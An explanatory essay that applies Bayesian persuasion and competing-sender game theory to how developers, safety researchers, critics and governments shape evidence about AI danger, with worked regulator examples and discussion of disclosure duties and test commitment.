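# Competition among those who warn about AI risk, and how much it reveals

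## Who sends signals about AI danger, and how far can one sender mislead?

Public decisions about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rest largely on evidence from people with a stake in the outcome. Developers test their own models. Researchers, critics and government bodies publish findings and opinions, and each gains or loses depending on what regulators and the public believe. The economics of persuasion, a branch of game theory, studies situations in which someone wants a particular decision and controls some of the information behind it, and the decision-maker knows this. Its results show how far such a party can influence the decision without lying, and when a rival with opposite interests makes that harder.

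A new model usually comes with several signals about its danger. The developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's safety test results and its safeguards. An outside evaluator with access to the model may publish a report, critics dispute one or both, and an official says whether the government is worried. People also argue about AI danger between releases. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at around 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for outside evaluators embedded in the companies and for slower development in both the United States and China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed him.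 President Trump rejected the idea because America might lose its lead over China. GZERO Media, an outlet for commentary on world politics, reported the dispute and argued that the risks were real but the talk of extinction was vague. It also pointed out that both Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the stock market.

### Four kinds of sender

A *sender* is anyone who produces or publishes evidence or claims about AI danger in order to influence a decision. The *receiver* is whoever uses this evidence or these claims to decide, such as a regulator, a legislature, a customer or the public. A *warner* is a sender who gains when the receiver responds more strongly to AI danger, and a *reassurer* is one who gains when the receiver responds less strongly.

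| Sender | Evidence it holds | Response it wants | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Tests and usage records of their own models, including unreleased ones | Permission to release; often also limits that bind their rivals | Revenue, investors' confidence, a say in the rules |
| Safety researchers | Their own experiments, tests on models they can reach, and (for employees) what they saw inside | Stricter safeguards, a slower pace | A safer outcome as they see it; funding and standing for their field |
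| Critics | Public documents, incidents, company finances | Less weight on extinction, more on harms already under way | Attention for their own causes, an audience |
| Governments | Intelligence, and reports they can order from companies | Support for their policy at home and abroad | Growth, security, a lead over rival states |

Developers usually both warn and reassure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups what developers should disclose about models used inside the company into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A report organised this way can say in its capabilities section that a model would help an attacker break into computer networks, and in its safety section that the safeguards hold. Readers then raise their estimate of what AI can do and lower their estimate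 of the harm this product will do. The same split appears in appeals for restraint. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow by themselves, and that they urge governments and rivals to limit the whole field. A developer in that position wants a strong response to AI in general but a mild one to its own next release.

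Developers' gains from warning about AI are less obvious than their gains from reassuring people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists the gains that critics allege: talk of existential risk makes the technology look powerful, gives executives influence over regulation, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It is disputed whether such talk brings in investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Critics have mixed interests too. GZERO Media played down extinction while warning of cyberattacks and bioweapons in the same piece, and it called for an international body modelled on a central bank.

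Governments both send and receive signals. The companies' appeals in September went to the White House, and the president's refusal was itself a message to voters, to the companies and to Beijing. As receivers, governments can order evidence to be produced, which no customer can do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the first goal of regulation should be to produce evidence, and its fifteen objectives include a register of frontier models and a duty on developers to carry out and report internal risk assessments. Governments and publics are not neutral judges of the signals they receive, because a restriction would cost many of the people who have to decide on it money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on the AI story.

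### Signals, beliefs and the point of action

A *signal* is a test, report or statement whose result depends, at least partly, on the true state of the world. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, describes it as a statistical relationship between truth and data. For each state, the signal fixes the probability of each possible result. If the states are "dangerous" and "safe" and the results are "alarm" and "clear", two numbers fully describe the signal, the chance of an alarm when the system is dangerous and the chance of an alarm when it is safe.

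A statement carries no information about danger if it is equally likely whether AI is dangerous or not. Much of what people say about AI is uninformative for this reason. The president's reply, that whoever wins AI wins, would probably have been the same whether current systems were harmless or deadly. So would a warning from a group that has issued one about every model so far.

The receiver's *prior* is its probability that a system is dangerous before it sees the signals, and the *posterior* is that probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. After an alarm,

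posterior = (prior × chance of alarm if dangerous) ÷ (overall chance of alarm).

The *action threshold* is the posterior at which the receiver switches from allowing a system to restricting it. It depends on how the receiver weighs a needless restriction against a missed danger. If the first causes a loss of C and the second a loss of D, restricting is better once the posterior exceeds C ÷ (C + D). A regulator who considers both mistakes equally bad has a threshold of 0.5, and one who considers a missed danger nine times as bad has a threshold of 0.1.

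### A lone warner, and a lone reassurer

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out exactly how far a single sender can mislead such a receiver. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender designs a test to serve its own interest and commits in advance to running it and reporting the result. Their example has a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. The numbers are the same if a safety group replaces the prosecutor and a regulator replaces the judge.

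The regulator's prior is 0.3 and its threshold is 0.5, so without further evidence it allows every system. The group wants every system restricted, whether or not it is dangerous. A perfect test would get it restrictions in 30% of cases. The group does better with a less accurate test that always sounds the alarm for a dangerous system and sounds it with probability 3/7 for a safe one. Out of 100 systems, the alarm sounds for all 30 dangerous ones and 30 of the 70 safe ones. The regulator knows the false-alarm rate, so each alarm brings its posterior to exactly 0.5, which is enough for it to restrict the system. It therefore restricts 60% of systems, half of them needlessly, even though nobody lied to it and it knew what the group wanted.

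No test could get the group a restriction in more than 60% of cases. By Bayes' rule, the average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior; here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Every restriction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, so restrictions in more than 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of cases would push the average above 0.3. For any prior p below a threshold t, the maximum share is p ÷ t.

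The best test for a warning group never misses a dangerous system, and its alarms are only just convincing enough to persuade the regulator. If the test sometimes cleared a dangerous system, the group could turn those clears into alarms, making its alarms both more frequent and more convincing. If an alarm pushed the regulator's posterior well above 0.5, the group could add more false alarms and still persuade the regulator.

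In the reverse case, the prior probability that a system is dangerous is 0.7, the regulator restricts by default, and the only sender is a developer who wants its systems on the market. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, so this regulator allows a system at a posterior of 0.5. (If it restricted instead, the developer would need a slightly stricter test, and almost as many systems would be allowed.) The developer designs a test that every safe system passes and that a dangerous system passes with probability 3/7. Out of 100 systems, 30 safe and 30 dangerous ones pass, so the regulator allows 60, half of them dangerous. A perfect test would have let through only the 30 safe ones.

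| Per 100 systems | Restricted | Needlessly restricted | Dangerous but allowed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.3, no test | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Prior 0.3, warner's test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Prior 0.3, perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prior 0.7, no test | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Prior 0.7, reassurer's test | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Prior 0.7, perfect test | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

As the last column shows, the regulator is right exactly as often with the warner's test as with no test, even though the test changes 60 decisions out of 100. The regulator avoids 30 missed dangers but imposes 30 needless restrictions, and it considers the two errors equally bad. The reassurer's test doesn't help the regulator either, so in both cases the sender gets the entire benefit of the information.

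In practice, then, the results to trust are those the sender did not hope for. The system is certainly safe if the warner's test clears it, and certainly dangerous if the reassurer's own test fails it. The results each sender hopes for are no more reliable than a coin toss.

Greater caution protects a regulator from false reassurance but exposes it to exaggerated warnings, and no threshold guards against both. A regulator that considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless restriction has a threshold of 0.1. If the prior is only 0.05, a warner can win restrictions in half of all cases, and nine in ten of those restrictions will be needless. If the prior is 0.3, a reassurer can get about 78 systems in 100 allowed, compared with 70 under a perfect test, and only about 8 of the 78 are dangerous.

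### What it takes to commit to a test

All of this assumes that the sender cannot distort or hide the result once it is known. That restriction helps the sender because it makes an alarm credible. Suppose the safety group could secretly run its test again whenever the first run came back clear, with independent errors in each run, and report only an alarm. A safe system would then set off an alarm in 33 cases out of 49, about 67%. A regulator who knew about the repeat tests would put the posterior probability of danger after an alarm at about 0.39 and would ignore the alarm. A regulator who did not know would restrict 77% of systems, well above the most that an honest sender could achieve.

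Kamenica and Gentzkow name several settings in which commitment is a fair approximation. American law obliges prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A software maker who offers a free trial lets the customer see the result directly. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender can withhold results without changing the outcome if the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify what the sender reports, because the receiver then counts silence against the sender. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reaches the same posteriors in a setting where the sender chooses what to disclose and, in some versions, may have no experiment to run. This result requires the receiver to respond to silence with the action the sender likes least.

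In AI, the nearest thing to a registered trial would be a protocol, published before anyone runs the test, that names the tasks, the number of runs and the pass mark, along with a promise to publish the results whatever they are. A system card alone falls short of this because the developer writes it after seeing the results and has some choice about which to feature. Safety frameworks that state in advance which test score will trigger which safeguard come closer, but a developer can rewrite its own framework, so the promise depends on the developer's reputation. Reputation may help, since Kamenica's review cites work in which a long-lived sender facing a series of short-lived receivers can, under some conditions, build the credibility that the model assumes.

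Legal duties give firmer support to honest reporting. Charnock and colleagues point to the periodic private reports that developers owe under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But a developer that must report its findings can still choose what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow make this point with their prosecutor, who must disclose every result but chooses which forensic tests to order. The prosecutor can use the 3/7 test and still report honestly. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also warned that developers may withhold information where the law adds liability without protection, and suggested safe-harbour rules for those who report early.

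### How well the model fits AI

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much from commitment as from any other form of communication, from selective disclosure to plain talk, so 60% is the most any warner can achieve with this receiver. This limit holds only if the receiver reasons by Bayes' rule and understands how the sender built the test. If the public reads every alarm as proof of danger, a warner could get it to restrict everything.

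"Full information" also means less than the whole truth. Because no investigation uncovers everything, Kamenica and Gentzkow redefine the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. This doesn't harm the mathematics, but an honest AI developer whose best test is poor can reveal everything their model requires, and the system may still be dangerous.

The shared prior is probably the least realistic assumption. Hubinger's 10% and GZERO Media's scepticism reflect starting beliefs that were far apart, not different readings of one test result. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, drops the assumption. In its example, a politician designs a policy experiment to get more effort out of a bureaucrat. No experiment can help the politician if the two share a prior, and the paper examines what changes when their priors differ. In the regulator's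 case, the safety group's test always detects danger but also sounds the alarm in 3/7 of safe cases. A group that sincerely puts the probability of danger at 0.6 expects an alarm 77% of the time, while the regulator, at 0.3, expects one 60% of the time. The group will feel that it is merely describing the world, but it will still prefer this test to a perfect one, which it expects would bring restrictions in only 60% of cases.

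Several papers model related problems. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) gives the general theory of rival senders, in which each can add to what the others reveal but cannot subtract from it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) adapts this kind of game to AI alignment, with AI systems as the senders. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), commentators decide whether to pay for a proper check of a developer's claims before advising users, but nobody designs a test to persuade. The closest match is *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, in which two competing companies each hold private warning evidence and choose whether to show it to the other. In that model, selective disclosure meant to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in shared evidence, and a warning is most credible when the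 rival is close to being able to verify it alone. However, the receiver is a competitor, and none of these papers models warners and reassurers addressing a regulator or a public. Applying persuasion theory to the argument over AI risk therefore means interpreting general results, and each assumption needs a separate check against the facts.

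## Why should a rival sender bring out more of the truth?

The lone warner got 60 of 100 systems restricted because nobody investigated its alarms further. Suppose a developer who wants those systems on the market can order a second, perfectly accurate test of every system that set off the alarm. The developer pays for the tests out of self-interest, and they show that half of the 60 systems are safe. The regulator then restricts only the other 30 and gets every decision right.

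Gentzkow and Kamenica built a general theory around this kind of follow-up. In their model, any number of senders each choose a test at the same time. Tests cost nothing, and every sender can choose any test, including one that depends on a rival's results, such as the developer's test, which covers only the systems that set off the alarm. Everyone starts with the same prior and no private information about the true state. The receiver sees which tests the senders chose, and the senders then report their results in verifiable messages. They can withhold results but not fake them, and the possible outcomes are the same as if the receiver had read the results itself.

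### Adding without subtracting

One set of signals is *more informative* than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it, whatever the decision. Economists call this ranking the Blackwell order. *Full revelation*, in which the receiver learns the true state for certain, is at the top, and no evidence is at the bottom. The order leaves many pairs unranked, because each report may help with a decision where the other is useless.

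In *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, given what the other senders reveal, a sender can bring about any outcome that is at least as informative, and no other, because it can add to its rivals' evidence but can't remove any. They compare this to a game in which each player picks a whole number, zero or higher, and everyone's payoff depends only on the total. Any player can raise the total as far as it likes, but can't bring it below the sum of the others' numbers. The total may therefore end up higher than everyone wants, but it can't stay at a level that some player would like to raise.

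An outcome is an *equilibrium* if no sender can gain by changing its own test while the others keep theirs. If some sender would prefer a more informative outcome, it can produce that outcome by changing only its own test, so the current outcome is not an equilibrium.

The argument assumes that the receiver reads everything at no cost and understands it, so no sender can subtract information. A developer who could bury a critic's finding under a hundred irrelevant reports would in effect be subtracting. The argument also assumes that senders have a wide choice of tests, so any of them can always add information. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting where senders can always do this *Blackwell-connected*, and the condition fails if, for instance, only one sender has access to the system.

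### Beliefs at which a sender stops

To find the equilibria, we need to know when a sender would want to add evidence. A sender's *value function* gives its expected payoff at each posterior the receiver might hold, given how the receiver would act. If the warner gets 1 when the regulator restricts a system and 0 when it doesn't, its value function is 0 at posteriors below 0.5 and 1 at 0.5 or above.

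The *concavification* of the value function is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. On a graph, it looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the value function. Its height at a given posterior is the most the sender could expect from one further test of its choice if the receiver started at that posterior. The warner's concavification rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the 60% limit on restrictions that a lone warner faces.

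Where the two functions are equal, the sender can't gain by releasing further evidence, and the posterior is a *coincident belief* for that sender. The warner's coincident beliefs are 0 and everything from 0.5 up. The reassurer gets a payoff of 1 when the regulator allows a system, so its value function is 1 below 0.5 and 0 from there on. Its string stays at 1 up to 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at a belief of 1, where danger is certain. Its coincident beliefs are 1 and everything below 0.5.

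Gentzkow and Kamenica's main theorem is that, in any game with two or more senders, a set of posterior beliefs whose average equals the prior is an equilibrium outcome if and only if every belief in it is coincident for every sender. A belief is coincident for a sender if that sender can't expect to gain by revealing more information once the receiver holds it.

The proof has two directions. If a posterior is not coincident for some sender, that sender can gain by running an extra test whenever the receiver reaches that posterior. If every posterior is coincident for every sender, all the senders can choose the same test, which produces exactly those posteriors. No sender can then reduce what the receiver learns, because the others are still running the test, and no sender wants to increase it. The theorem needs at least two senders because a lone sender can reduce what it reveals, which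 makes the condition necessary but not sufficient in the one-sender case.

The theorem makes equilibria much easier to find than in most games. One can find each sender's coincident beliefs separately and keep those that are coincident for every sender, without working out how each sender responds to every possible move by the others.

### The regulator with a warner and a reassurer

The warner is content when the audience's belief is 0 or at least 0.5, and the reassurer is content when it is below 0.5 or exactly 1. Both are content only at 0 and 1, so full revelation is the only equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica get the same result in their courtroom example when a defence attorney opposes the prosecutor.

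The table below gives the chance that the regulator restricts a system at four uncertain posteriors, and how the sender who is losing at each one could change that chance. A decisive test settles the question for certain. The last column assumes that the other sender adds nothing.

| Posterior | Who gains from more evidence | Restricted now | After a decisive test | After that sender's best test |
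|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Warner | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.49 | Warner | 0% | 49% | 98% |
| 0.5 | Reassurer | 100% | 50% | Just over 0% |
| 0.8 | Reassurer | 100% | 80% | Just over 60% |

When the regulator puts the chance of danger at 0.5, the reassurer can halve the chance of restriction with a decisive test, but it could do far better with a slanted one. If its follow-up test catches about one dangerous system in 25 and passes everything else, the regulator puts the chance of danger for the systems that pass at about 0.49. That is just below the threshold, so it allows them and restricts only about 2% of the systems that had set off the alarm. But the warner can then add a slanted test of its own and get 98% of the passed systems restricted. Either sender's slanted test can be answered with another unless the regulator is already certain. Since the senders choose at the same moment, this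 exchange need not take place, because each can work out how the other would respond to a test that leaves the regulator uncertain.

With both senders present, the regulator learns which systems are dangerous, so it restricts those 30 and allows the 70 safe ones. With either sender alone, it would be right only 70 times in 100. The warner's slanted test wouldn't improve its decisions, and the reassurer would run no test because the regulator already allows everything. The result doesn't depend on what the regulator does at exactly 0.5. If it allows the system there, 0.5 moves from the warner's list to the reassurer's, and 0 and 1 are still the only beliefs on both lists.

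The developer and the safety group each have to run their own decisive test. If either side's test left any doubt, the other would do better by adding a slanted test than a decisive one. The duplication keeps both sides honest. A regulator who dropped one of the two tests to save money would get a slanted one from whichever side was left.

### Three senses of more competition

"More competition" can mean that senders stop coordinating, that more of them take part, or that their interests move further apart. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a separate result for each.

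The *collusive outcome* is what senders would reveal if they chose jointly to serve their combined interest. When they act separately, the equilibrium outcome can't be less informative than the collusive one, unless every sender is indifferent between the two. If the collusive outcome were more informative and not everyone was indifferent, at least one sender would prefer it and could bring it about alone. The comparison is useful for judging a merger between two companies that both publish evidence, but not for a warner and a reassurer whose interests are exactly opposed, because they have no combined interest to serve.

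When another sender joins two or more existing ones, every posterior must also be coincident for the newcomer, so some equilibria may disappear and no new ones can appear. Full revelation always remains an equilibrium, because no sender can add information once the truth is known. If the set of equilibria shrinks, it therefore shrinks towards full revelation. Going from one sender to several requires a different argument, but the result is similar. The outcome can't be less informative than what the lone sender would have chosen, unless that sender is indifferent.

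The variety of senders' preferences matters more here than the number of senders. A newcomer with the same preferences as an existing sender has the same coincident beliefs and removes nothing from the set. Ten more safety groups that all want every system restricted therefore add nothing to the first, while one developer who wants the opposite changes the result completely. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) analyses a different setting, in which the number of senders does matter. Each sender discloses only the quality of its own proposal, and all compete for the same customer. Each discloses more as the number of senders grows, but full disclosure is reached only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

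Gentzkow and Kamenica vary how far two senders' interests diverge by splitting their payoffs into a shared part, f, and a contested part, g. One sender gets f + bg and the other gets f − bg, where b is the weight of the disagreement. As b grows, the set of equilibria again shrinks towards full revelation.

The trial of a confessed terrorist illustrates the effect of a shared interest. The judge will convict if the intelligence service probably obtained the confession lawfully, and initially puts the probability of that at 0.3. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence attorney an acquittal, but neither wants terrorist organisations to learn whether the service uses torture. A parameter c measures how heavily the attorneys weigh this shared concern. If c is below 4, their opposition dominates and full revelation is the only equilibrium. If it is above 25, both prefer to reveal nothing.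 If c is 16, one of the attorneys would want to add evidence whenever the judge's updated probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, but neither would outside that range. In the least informative equilibrium, the judge ends up at 0.75 in a tenth of cases and at 0.25 in the rest, and is right 75% of the time. Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. If the attorneys could agree on what to reveal, they would reveal nothing.

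### Exactly opposed interests

When two senders want exactly opposite things, the only further condition for full revelation is that their payoffs are not linear in the receiver's posterior.

Suppose a campaign group's donations rise in proportion to the public's fear of AI, and a developer's sales fall by the same amount. Averaged over a test's possible results, the public's belief after the test equals its belief before, so no test can raise donations or reduce sales on average. Neither side gains from adding evidence, whatever the public already believes, and every outcome is an equilibrium, including complete silence. In the regulator's case, the warner and the reassurer are at odds because a small change in belief at the threshold for action reverses the decision.

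If the senders' interests are exactly opposed and some payoff is non-linear in this way between every two possible states, full revelation is the only equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved this for senders who can tailor their tests to each other's results. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) shows that it also holds without this ability. In its model, each sender commissions its own study, and the studies' results are independent given the true state. This is closer to how a developer and an outside laboratory would work.

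A sender in this position can't follow up a rival's result, but it can produce evidence strong enough to outweigh it. Suppose the developer chooses a test that passes every safe system and fails 90% of dangerous ones. Out of 100 systems, 30 of them dangerous, 27 fail and 73 pass, including 3 dangerous ones. Without other evidence, the regulator would allow all 73. The safety group now runs an independent test that flags every dangerous system and 3 in 70 safe ones. Among the systems that passed the developer's test, it flags three dangerous and three safe ones. The regulator therefore gives each of these six a 0.5 probability of being dangerous and restricts them all. Together with the 27 that failed, that makes 33 restricted systems, compared with 30 if the developer had run a decisive test. If the developer's test caught 99% of dangerous systems, the group would still gain, but by less.

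The general proof is similar. Each sender can guarantee itself the payoff it would get under full revelation by revealing everything. Because one sender's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that in equilibrium. If one sender left any doubt that mattered to the decision, the other could find a test extreme enough to get more than its full-revelation payoff, so no such doubt can remain in equilibrium.

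Several of Ravindran and Cui's further results bring the theory closer to public disputes:

- If the receiver chooses between two actions and the senders care only about which one it takes, any two senders who prefer different actions count as exactly opposed, however unequal their stakes. A developer with billions in revenue at risk and a small charity would both be trying to shift the same probability.
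- One group of senders with exactly opposed interests is enough. Other senders may want anything at all without undoing the result.
- If interests are nearly opposed, every equilibrium is close to full revelation, so the result does not collapse at the first small overlap.
- It also holds for most payoffs when a sender can choose only how many times to repeat a standard test, provided there is no limit on the number and a sender can also opt for full revelation outright. An evaluator who reruns a fixed benchmark is in a similar position, although no number of runs will uncover a danger the benchmark doesn't measure.

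Rivals may still leave out facts that don't affect the decision. In Ravindran and Cui's lobbying example, an oil company and an environmental group try to influence a politician who can pass no law, a weak law or a strong law on climate change, and the threat may be low, medium or high. If the politician would pass the strong law for either a medium or a high threat, there is an equilibrium in which the lobbyists never reveal which it is. The politician loses nothing. Similarly, a regulator might learn for certain that a system is dangerous enough to restrict, while an insurer who needs to know how dangerous it is learns very little.

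### Where the independent-test result fails

When senders' interests are not nearly opposed, Ravindran and Cui's result fails in a way that Gentzkow and Kamenica's doesn't. If senders run their tests independently, adding a sender can create an equilibrium that is strictly less informative than every equilibrium without it. Moving two senders' interests further apart can have the same effect, so information may fall at first and recover only as their interests become completely opposed.

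Having too few tests to choose from can be just as harmful, even when the senders' interests are exactly opposed. In Ravindran and Cui's example, the receiver starts with a belief of 0.5. The first sender wins if the receiver ends up at exactly 0.25 or 0.75, and the second wins at exactly 0.26 or 0.74. Each sender can run a test that leads to its own winning beliefs, run a nearly worthless test that shifts beliefs just enough to turn a rival's win into a loss, or do nothing. In the only equilibrium, both run the nearly worthless test, and the receiver's belief stays within about 0.03 of 0.5. Either sender alone would have moved it to one of its own winning beliefs. Nobody has such preferences in real life, but the example proves that opposed interests are not enough. The senders also need a wide enough choice of tests, or they may spoil each other's evidence.

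Full revelation can leave most of a group of receivers worse off. Ravindran and Cui describe three voters who choose between two politicians, with two equally likely states. In the first state, voter one mildly prefers politician A and voter two strongly prefers B. In the second, voter one strongly prefers B and voter two mildly prefers A. Voter three always prefers A. With no information, the first two voters choose B, who wins. Once the state is known, one of them mildly prefers A and votes with voter three, so A wins in both states. The first two voters are worse off on average, because each gets a slightly better result half the time and a much worse one the other half. Treating a legislature or an electorate as a single receiver can hide these losses.

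### Why the claim is only that competition "tends" to help

Gentzkow and Kamenica write in their abstract that greater competition "tends to increase the amount of information revealed". The qualifier "tends to" allows for three separate difficulties.

One limitation is that the results apply to *pure strategies*, in which each sender settles on a single test. If a sender picks its test at random, its rival can't tailor an addition to it, and the senders can't reach some more informative outcomes. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, constructed examples in which adding a sender loses information when senders randomise, and others in which the loss occurs because senders can't correlate their tests freely or because they move in turn. Safety groups and developers probably don't choose their tests at random, but each often has to guess what the other has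 run, which also makes tailoring difficult.

A second difficulty is that full revelation is always an equilibrium when there are two or more senders, even if none of them wants it. Suppose two developers would both rather publish nothing. If each expects the other to publish everything, neither can gain by holding back, because the regulator will learn the truth anyway. The model therefore allows full disclosure by two companies that both want secrecy, a prediction Gentzkow and Kamenica themselves call unappealing. So the existence of a fully revealing equilibrium is no evidence that competition works.

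When a game has several equilibria, there is good reason to expect the least informative ones in practice. Whenever one equilibrium is more informative than another, every sender likes the less informative one at least as much, since any sender who preferred the other could have moved to it alone. The two secretive developers would therefore settle on silence. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) gives this some computational support from cases where the senders' interests are not exactly opposed, where a numerical search found outcomes that the senders prefer to full revelation and that none of them can improve on by slightly changing their test. For the least informative equilibria, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding senders or setting their interests further apart never makes the outcome less informative, provided all senders can choose from the same tests. The game between the warner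 and the reassurer has only one equilibrium, so the question of which to expect doesn't arise.

The third difficulty is that "never less informative" does not mean "at least as informative", because two outcomes may be impossible to rank. Under competition, a receiver may learn different facts, and these may not be the ones it needs. This can't happen when a warner and a reassurer are exactly opposed, because together they reveal everything, and full revelation ranks above every other outcome. It can happen when senders have interests in common.

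Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with one important and one trivial question, which can be adapted to the regulator. The important question is whether a system is dangerous, and the trivial one is which of two labels describes it better. At the start, the two answers to each question are equally likely. A correct decision about danger is worth 1 to the regulator, and the right label is worth 0.01. The regulator can also choose a neutral label, which is worth two thirds as much as the right one, so it does this unless it is more than two-thirds sure which of the other two is right. Two senders have the same slightly odd preferences. They gain only if the regulator decides correctly about danger and also uses the neutral label.

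A single sender, or two acting together, would reveal whether the system was dangerous and nothing about the label, and the regulator would get about 1.007. But if the senders compete, there is also an equilibrium in which both reveal the right label and neither reveals anything about danger. The regulator then picks the right label but has to guess about danger, so it gets 0.51 on average. Neither sender can gain by revealing more, because the regulator will never use the neutral label as long as the other sender's test settles which label is right. Considering only the least informative equilibria doesn't rule this one out, because no equilibrium is less informative.

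The example is fragile, because if either sender benefited even slightly from a correct decision about danger, whatever the label, that sender would add the missing test and the bad equilibrium would disappear. But the example still rules out a theorem that competition always leaves the receiver better off.

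## What if only the developer can test its own model?

The safety group and the developer in the regulator's case kept each other honest because either could test any system as thoroughly as it liked. With the most advanced AI models, usually only the company that built the model can do that. Nobody else has the model before release, and even afterward only the company has the training data, the internal logs and the earlier versions. An outsider who suspects that a test was slanted may have no way to counter it.

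### What each sender must be able to do alone

Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if, whatever the other senders reveal, each sender can alone raise the total information to any feasible level that is more informative. A level is feasible if the senders could reach it by some combination of their tests. With two or more senders, competition is guaranteed not to reveal less than collusion, whatever the senders want, if and only if the setting is Blackwell-connected.

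The condition is sufficient because any sender who wants more revealed can then reveal it alone. To see that it is also necessary, suppose it fails, so that one sender can't reach some more informative outcome while the others' choices stay the same. Suppose also that this sender strongly wants that outcome and the others are indifferent. They would produce it if they colluded, but when they compete, the sender who wants it can't produce it alone and the others have no reason to help. So wherever the condition fails, competition does worse than collusion for some set of preferences, though not necessarily for those of the actual senders.

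A quick check is whether each sender, working alone, could produce everything that all of them could produce together. Two evaluators who may each run a model 100 times fail this check, because together they could run it 200 times. Passing isn't quite sufficient. If each evaluator must run either no batches of tests or at least two, and one has already run two, another can't bring the total to exactly three. But the check is already hard to pass, because the senders fail it if there is even one informative log file that only the developer can open.

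### Drug companies that stay silent

Gentzkow and Kamenica's main example has two drug companies, each able to test only its own drug. Each drug works for any given customer with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half the customers are eager and always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half are cautious and buy it only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each company either reveals nothing or lets every customer find out whether its drug works for them. The table gives the share of all customers who buy from company 1, then the share who buy from company 2.

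| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If both companies are silent, they split the eager customers and the cautious ones don't buy. If only company 1 reveals, it wins everyone for whom its drug works, a fifth of the market. The other four fifths of eager customers know that drug 1 won't help them, so they buy drug 2 without knowing whether it will work, which gives company 2 40% of the market. If both reveal, at least one drug works for 36% of customers, so 36% of the cautious ones buy as well.

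Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does (0.25 against 0.20, or 0.40 against 0.34), so neither reveals anything. If they acted together, they would both reveal and sell more. Customers would gain too, since eager ones would get a drug that works 36% of the time instead of 20%.

The result reverses once each company can test the other's drug. Company 1 always gains when customers learn about drug 2. Its share rises from 0.25 to 0.40 if its own drug is still untested, and from 0.20 to 0.34 if company 2 has already tested it. The same is true for company 2, so each tests its rival's drug and customers learn everything, even though neither company has become more public-spirited. If only company 1 can test both drugs, it tests its rival's and keeps quiet about its own, which gives it a share of 0.40 and company 2 a share of 0.20.

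AI developers resemble these companies if some customers will buy a model without evidence that it is safe, while others, such as hospitals or banks, wait for that evidence. Good results would bring in the cautious customers, but the developer that publishes first loses eager customers to its rival if the results are bad.

### Limited evidence, half-truths and races

In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, one company sells food with genetically modified ingredients and another sells food without them. Both can study whether modified food is safe. Doubt about its safety hurts the first company a lot and helps the second a little. If either could settle the question alone, the first would do so. If each can produce only a limited amount of evidence, the first produces all it can and the second produces none, although their joint profits would be highest if both produced all they could.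 The first would pay the second to investigate, but they can't write an enforceable contract. Consumers therefore get half the possible evidence, and the margin of error is about 41% wider than it would be with all of it. An AI developer whose sales suffer from a general fear of AI agents might be in the first company's position if a competitor sells a tamer product.

People who know about a risk may stay silent even when everyone wants the public to know the truth. This can happen when the public needs two facts and knowing only one is worse than knowing neither. For example, an AI company might know that its model can break into a power grid's software, while the grid's operator might know that the flaws have since been repaired. Either would publish both facts if it knew them, but each knows only one and may stay silent rather than publish it alone.

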